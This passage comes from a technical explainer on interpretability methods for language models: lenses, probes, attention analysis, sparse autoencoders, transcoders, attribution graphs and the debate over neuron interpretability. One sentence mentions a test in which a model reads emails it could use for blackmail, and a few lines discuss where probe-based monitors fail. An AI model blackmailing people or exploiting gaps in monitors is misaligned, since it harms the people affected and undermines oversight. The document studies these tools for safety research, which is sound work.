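Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at predicting the output early, but researchers don't always want that. Researchers at Anthropic tried it on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red" (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and output predictions displaced "Mars". In the earliest layers, the matrix $A_\ell$ was nearly the identity, and the lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_\ell$, which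 is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They measure how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the end of the computation, rather than fitting a map to the model's predictions.

1. Take one prompt and add a small change $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final vector at that position, and through attention at every later position $t'$, changes by approximately

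$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit change in entry $k$ of the earlier vector.

2. Average these matrices over all starting positions, all later positions and a collection of prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

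The collection had 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. A single prompt's Jacobian reflects what the model does with a concept in that context, and averaging across prompts leaves the concept's usual effect.

3. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and continue as in the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

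If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again.

A stream with two entries shows the difference. Suppose layer $\ell$ represents Texas as $(1, 0)$, while the unembedding row for "Texas" is $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is zero, so the logit lens gives "Texas" no score. If later layers typically rotate the vector by a quarter turn, then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

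and "Texas" gets a score of one.

For a token with unembedding row $u_w$, the matching direction at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^{\top} u_w$. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared these directions with the plain rows $u_w$ in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The average cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, so the logit lens's assumption that they are the same is badly wrong for the first half of that model.

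For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass per entry of the stream, and each pass covers all layers. Llama-3.1-8B would need about 4 million passes for 1,000 prompts, but in Anthropic's tests a lens fitted on ten prompts already outperformed the other two lenses. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs (Nanda, 2026, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*).

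Nanda's argument for using derivatives rather than a fitted map is that a regression from $h_\ell$ to the final vector also learns whatever tends to follow from a concept. If the model is processing something about basketball, the regression predicts what later layers will derive from it. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the vector contains now.

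This argument is plausible but probably incomplete. Stein's lemma gives, for a Gaussian vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a least-squares regression. If the activations were Gaussian and the final vector depended only on them, the averaged derivative and the regression would be the same map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, with correction terms for real activations. Some of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also comes simply from including effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens limited to one position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

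### What the Jacobian lens shows at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude models by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the top words often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the top words become predictions of the next token.

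In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word was "orange" over a range of layers, then changed in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 reached the top around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only at the end.

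Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers look noisy because they contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read it. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of all its layers together and found an effective rank of 6.7, which means that small changes at the first layer affect the end of the network almost entirely through about seven of 4,096 directions. A lens made from such derivatives can't distinguish many concepts there. However, Fernando and Guitchounts didn't test lenses, and the layer where the noise ends clearly differs between models. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could read the name of a US state at layer 7 of 34.

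### Testing the readouts by intervention

A lens can produce sensible words without having found directions that matter to the model. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another. They take the lens directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two tokens as the columns of a matrix $V$, compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse), and swap the two numbers:

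$$h' = h + V\left(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\right)$$

The swap leaves the part of $h$ orthogonal to both directions unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although the word is not in the prompt. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often.

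Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is fairly good evidence that the model computes the animal first and the number of legs from it. If the intermediate swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

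### Limits and outside tests

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 reads emails it could use for blackmail, the readout contains only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they average the activations at the end of passages where that word would come next, and turn the average into a direction. The template lens handles long words well but sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Learned feature dictionaries don't depend on the vocabulary, but they take far more compute to train.

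The readout also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them, as when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and nobody has measured how often this happens. A concept can also rank high without belonging to the activation's verbalizable part. Gurnee and colleagues describe this part as a combination of a few lens directions, typically 25 or fewer, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) checked whether concepts that rank high in the readout also belong to that combination. The correlation was only 0.24, and in 90.9% of activations the concept's coefficient was exactly zero.

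Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read. He considers the lens useful for suggesting explanations of odd behavior but less useful for confirming them. He and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker. In the two-step factual prompts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's explanation predicts.

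He suspects that the Qwen prompts were too easy because they relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Results from Gemma-3-4B fit this suspicion. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country containing some city, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorized which capital goes with which city. When they asked for the capital of a US state, the state became readable first in 92% of cases. Countries and capitals therefore seem a poor test of two-step reasoning, at least in smaller models.

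The J-lens did less well in an independent test on GPT-2, where it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This was partly expected because the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to its purpose. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be good at, and fitting it on five times as much text didn't help. In another experiment on GPT-2 medium, the problem was traced to a few directions that $J_\ell$ amplifies too strongly, mostly for punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected lens slightly beat the logit lens. None of these tests measured whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts,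 so they don't contradict the results on Claude. But they suggest that anyone fitting a J-lens to a small model should compare it with the logit lens before relying on it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one question about an activation, such as whether the current noun is plural. It computes a weighted sum of the entries and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

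The researcher collects labeled sentences, runs the model on them, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. Training adjusts the probe's parameters $w$ and $b$ while the model's weights stay fixed.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries and the probe has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$.

| Noun | Activation $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability of plural |
|---|---|---|---|
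| report | (0.2, 1.1) | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| reports | (1.5, 0.6) | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The probe classifies both nouns correctly. With the usual loss, each training step moves $w$ by $-\eta\,(p - y)\,h$ and $b$ by $-\eta\,(p - y)$, where $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. One step of size $\eta = 1$ on "report" changes $w$ to about $(1.95, -1.25)$ and $b$ to $-0.73$, which lowers the probability that "report" is plural from 0.23 to 0.15.

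An even simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation for plural nouns minus the average for singular ones. In both cases $w$ is a direction in the stream, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it. If a concept has a single-token name, its J-lens direction can also serve as a probe, without any labelled examples. A trained probe can detect concepts that have no single-token name, but only those the researcher thought to label.

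What a probe learns depends on its training examples. If most of the plural nouns in the training set come late in long sentences, the probe may partly detect sentence length. Testing it on new sentences with the same pattern wouldn't reveal this, so the test set should include short sentences with plural nouns and long sentences with singular ones.

### Why decoding does not show use

A linear probe on 4,096 entries can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples for almost any set of activations, so accuracy on the training set means very little. The probe can also score well on new sentences by memorizing words, if the same nouns appear in the training and test sets.

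A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. The researcher assigns each noun a random label, keeps it the same in all sentences, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by learning which noun got which label. If this kind of probe scores 97% on grammatical number, that is weak evidence that the model represents number as such when the probe also scores 95% on the random labels, and much stronger evidence when it scores 60% on them.

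Lenses need a similar comparison. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to answer questions step by step, and checked whether the final answer was readable before the model had written any reasoning. For questions about a single fact, the J-lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the prompt in 92% of cases, and a plausible wrong answer in at most 5%. For puzzles about putting objects in order, it ranked the right answer first in 5% of cases and a wrong one in 16 to 20%. The model seems to solve these puzzles only while writing out its reasoning.

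These controls show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For that, the researcher has to change the activation. The simplest way is to remove the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Removing the component along $w = (2, -1)$ changes the activation for "reports" from $(1.5, 0.6)$ to $(0.54, 1.08)$, which makes its weighted sum zero. If the model then stops making the verb agree with the noun, and removing a random component of the same size doesn't have this effect, the model was using that direction. If the verb still agrees, a second copy of the information or later layers may have compensated for the removal.

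The clearest example of readable but unused information comes from the same Gemma model. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens shows "Texas" at both the token "Dallas" and the last token, "is". Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state with another at each place, in 40 pairs of prompts. This produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at the city token, but at most 8% of the time at the last token. The last token still matters, since copying its entire vector from a prompt about another city changes the answer from layer 25 on. But the model doesn't compute the capital from the copy of "Texas" there, and no readout could have shown which of the two copies it uses.

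Whether the model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

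A lens can also fail to show information that the model has. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines at roughly the right column, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the J-lens shows no numbers unless someone asks for the count.

Even when intervening along a probe direction works, a small part of that direction may cause most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues made probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 two-step prompts and split each probe into a part composed of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part had only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swaps along it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swaps along the remainder changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the J-lens part was also held at its original values. Most of what such a probe detects correlates with the concept but has little influence on the answer.

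### Choosing a layer

The best layer to read depends on the purpose. Late layers are best for predicting the next token, and middle layers are best for finding intermediate results. For a monitor that only has to flag certain prompts, as in some deployed products, the best layer is the one where the probe makes the fewest errors on new data. Explaining an answer requires a layer where changing the information changes the answer, and that layer also depends on the token. In the Dallas example, copying the vector at the city token from another prompt changes the answer up to layer 24 and has no effect afterwards, because the vectors at later tokens already contain the needed information by then. A researcher who tested only layer 28 would wrongly conclude that the city token never mattered.

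Trying every layer and reporting the best one makes any method look better than it is. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, avoids this by fixing the layer in advance at two-thirds of the depth (layer 40 of 60 in one model and 27 of 40 in another). Zahedi and colleagues instead chose the best layer on half of their prompt pairs and measured success on the other half. Their success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points, so choosing the best layer had inflated their results only slightly. For probes, researchers usually choose the layer using a third set of examples reserved for that purpose.

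DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream to several vectors at each position, so researchers must also choose whether to fit a lens or probe to all of these vectors or to the mixture of them that the next block receives. A lens or probe fitted to all the vectors won't generally work on the mixture.

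## Reading attention heads, MLP neurons and learned features

A lens or probe can show that the residual stream contains "Texas" at layer 20, but not which attention head or MLP added it, or what that component responded to. To find out, researchers have to read inside the blocks, where they must first choose a unit. For attention they mostly use the head. For MLPs they disagree about whether to use the model's own neurons or features that a second network learns, and this disagreement became much sharper in autumn 2026.

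### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let $x_i$ be the normalized stream vector at position $i$. Before the softmax, one head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top} W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{128}}$$

and with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, the head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\; W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query-key circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, sets where an attention head attends, and the value-output circuit, $W_O W_V$, sets what it copies. Rotary position embeddings affect only the query-key circuit.

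The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The usual explanation needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and copies "Aunt" into the stream there. The vector at "Sally" now contains the name and also the information that "Aunt" preceded it.
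2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" produces a query that matches any position preceded by "Aunt", so its query-key circuit gives "Sally" a high score.
3. The head's value-output circuit copies "Sally" to the last position, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, checked this explanation in Haiku. They wrote each stream vector as a sum of learned features, with strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$. Up to some leftover terms, the score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

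$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's queries and keys.

The steps were roughly right, but the matching was more complicated than in the textbook version. The heads that carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally" attended to "Aunt" mainly because they matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The later heads attended most to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from only the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" did show the textbook match, between "Mary" at the end of the prompt and a feature for the token after "Mary", alongside the aunt-and-uncle match.

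They had to change 3 to 10% of the model's heads at once to get these effects. Holding the attention weights of all other heads fixed cut the number needed by more than half, so they suspect that later heads had compensated for the changes, as in the removal experiments of McGrath and colleagues.

### Why an attention pattern does not explain an output

The attention weights of a head are easy to display, and for the prompt above they would show the last token attending to "Sally". This is correct, but it leaves most of the computation out. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much a head contributes to the link between a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ as

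$$f_s\, f_t\,\left(d_t^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, d_s\right)\alpha(p_t, p_s)$$

The attention weight is only the last factor in a head's contribution to the link between a source feature and a target feature. If the value-output circuit maps the source feature to a vector orthogonal to the target feature, the head contributes nothing to that link, however strongly it attends.

A head can also change the information it copies. Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and a limited set of heads connects features for "small" to features for "large". An attention pattern would show only that these heads attend to "petit". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" feature in the heads' queries, the model began to predict synonyms of "small".

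Another omission is why a head attends to particular tokens. When asked in a multiple-choice question what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B" by attending to the tokens of option B, but this doesn't explain how it selected that option. The query-key terms showed that the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on those tokens. Moving this feature to another option changed the answer.

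Even the feature pairs explain only the scores, while the weights depend on competition between positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 and each of the other 13 tokens has 0. The weight on "Sally" is then

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 13} \approx 0.81$$

If one other token's score rises to 4, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.45, even though its own score stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing tokens matter.

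### Neurons and superposition

A neuron in an MLP adds its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so describing it means finding out when it activates and what it adds. This is hard for many neurons because they activate on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

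The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For instance, two neurons can hold three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

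If only the first concept is present, the neurons have the values $(1, 0)$. The dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves just the first concept. If the first two are present together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves both at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons look polysemantic, since the first neuron's value changes for all three concepts.

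Neurons can also come to respond to several concepts without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron activates only for A, the model predicts that case perfectly but must split its probability among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron activates for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would favor the neuron that responds to both, even though no concept is represented by its own combination of neurons.

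### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is the problem, a researcher can try to recover the concept directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a second, much wider network that takes an activation $x$, expresses it as a few active features, and rebuilds it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights and the directions $d_i$ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on active features:

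$$L_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with the three directions $d_i$ and matching encoder weights rebuilds each single concept exactly. When the first two concepts occur together, it gives each half its true strength, so the rebuilt vector is half the correct length. The penalty also causes error. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, minimizing $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder always underestimates the feature's strength.

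Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They mostly analyzed a version with 4,096 features, whose features they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. They looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder had worked, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

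An SAE can attach to any activation, including the residual stream or the output of an attention block. It describes only what is there, not how the MLP produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a typical feature is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back through an MLP gives enormous circuits. Their alternative, the transcoder, takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output through a wider layer in which few features are active:

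$$L_{\mathrm{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Like a neuron, a transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another, so the analyst can study these features instead of the MLP's actual neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

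$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

They minimize the squared error summed over all layers. Their sparsity penalty uses a tanh, which levels off, so it penalizes a strong feature only slightly more than a moderately strong one.

| Unit | Reads | Has to reproduce | Needs training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | MLP input | Nothing, since it is part of the model | No |
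| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activation at one place | The same activation | Yes |
| Transcoder feature | MLP input | Output of the same MLP | Yes |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | MLP input at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | Yes |

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links features to describe how a model produced one output. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the matching initial, and those features lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

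They build a graph in the following steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its attention weights and the denominators of its norms. Treat both as constants from here on.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference between the two as a separate error term.
3. For each pair of active features $s$ and $t$, compute $A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and value-output circuits.
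4. Remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behavior explained by about 20%.

When attention and norms are fixed and the MLPs are replaced, everything between two features is linear, so each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming links. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses the same linearity to compute a graph in one backward pass, and interprets the important query-key circuits separately.

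The error terms in step 2 make the graph match the model. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's predictions, from a local one, which adds the errors back. Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement for their 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly with under 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's half the time. The local version always reproduces the original output, but only because the errors are added back, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

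The remaining error is substantial. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had about 88 active features per token and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. Each error term in the graph has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also reports that these terms carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially for unusual prompts. This is a problem for safety work, because the prompts that most need explaining are often unusual.

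A cross-layer transcoder reduces the influence of errors but can misrepresent the sequence of steps. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence from the input to the output passed only through features with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. If the model strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the shorter graph gets the mechanism wrong, although it is easier to read.

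Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. How strongly one feature influenced another in the graph correlated well (0.72) with the effect of switching off the first. When activations were changed, the replacement model's response one layer later pointed in roughly the same direction as the original model's (cosine 0.8), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Anthropic says the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built their own versions for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

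Fixing the attention weights also means that the original graphs omit the query-key circuits. Kamath and colleagues add them back. Between two features ten layers apart in a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B, information can take about $33^{10}$ routes, because it can pass through any of 32 heads or the residual connection at each layer. To avoid tracing so many routes, they train autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and link only neighboring layers. However, the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the links may hold only for the prompt being studied.

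### The dispute over neurons

Everything in the last two subsections assumes that neurons are too tangled to use directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", in four sentence patterns that included relative clauses and phrases such as "near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it.

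A circuit here is a set of neurons, with the same neuron at two token positions counted twice. To test one, they replaced all other neurons with their average values and measured $m$, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. With $M$ for the intact model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every neuron averaged, a circuit $C$ has

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

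A good circuit scores close to 1, and averaging out the circuit itself should bring the score close to 0.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's 4,096 outputs, which come after the down matrix. Arora and colleagues used the 14,336 neurons before that matrix and found circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the model applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, whereas each output is a mixture of neurons.

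They also changed how they choose neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Theirs, called RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed, takes a single gradient and scores each neuron $v$ by

$$\left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts. With RelP, circuits of 100 to 200 neurons almost fully controlled the verb, about as few as the features needed from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

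The result is strong for this task, but a hundred neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the test averages out neurons and leaves the attention heads running. Heads have to carry the noun's number to the verb. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They hand-picked 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons for their meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. This is good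 evidence that single neurons can matter, but because the 23 were hand-picked, it doesn't show how interpretable the other 234 are.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata made the broader claim that the field had misread its own evidence. He had helped find the original example of superposition, a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing in the network reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. He argues that most neurons that look polysemantic began with one meaning and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

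In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. A neuron in a gated MLP can activate positively or negatively, and each sign is a pole. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one main job each. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. I read the 90% as an expert's impression and wouldn't use it as a measurement.

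The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, simulating the neuron token by token from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

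*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. It did not check this in the model Goodfire used.

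A small circuit for one behavior can exist in a model that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to write ordinary text, so the count of 286,000 neurons is compatible with Arora's hundred or so. Arora and colleagues preserve one difference between two verb forms and set the other neurons to their averages, while inneratom-ai preserves the predictions for all tokens and sets the others to zero, which can do more damage.

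In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds rather than only what activates it. They describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but mostly ones whose concepts relate to the fact.

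How useful the "John" neuron is depends on the purpose. It can help explain why the model wrote "John", but a monitor that used it to detect password cracking would also flag text about Bible study.

### What learned features still offer

The most direct evidence for learned features comes from Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that both kinds of transcoder scored clearly higher than neurons on interpretability, though the comparison used only neurons above a certain activation strength. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never ran its gradient-based tracing on neurons, which would have been the simplest control. The objection is fair, but their own benchmark has a similar gap, because it compares neurons with ordinary autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders.

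Learned features also give shorter descriptions. Haiku's transcoder uses 235 features per token, compared with 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3. The models and tests differ, and the transcoder's description is much less accurate, but a thousandfold difference still matters to anyone reading it. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them.

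Some parts of a transformer, such as attention heads, have no neurons. To explain why a head attends from one position to another, an analyst has to break down the residual stream vectors at both positions. The analyst could use the contributions of individual neurons, but halfway through Llama-3.1-8B there are 229,376 neurons to consider at each position, and over 50 billion pairs. Features of the residual stream make the calculation manageable, so the case for using features looks stronger for attention than for MLPs.

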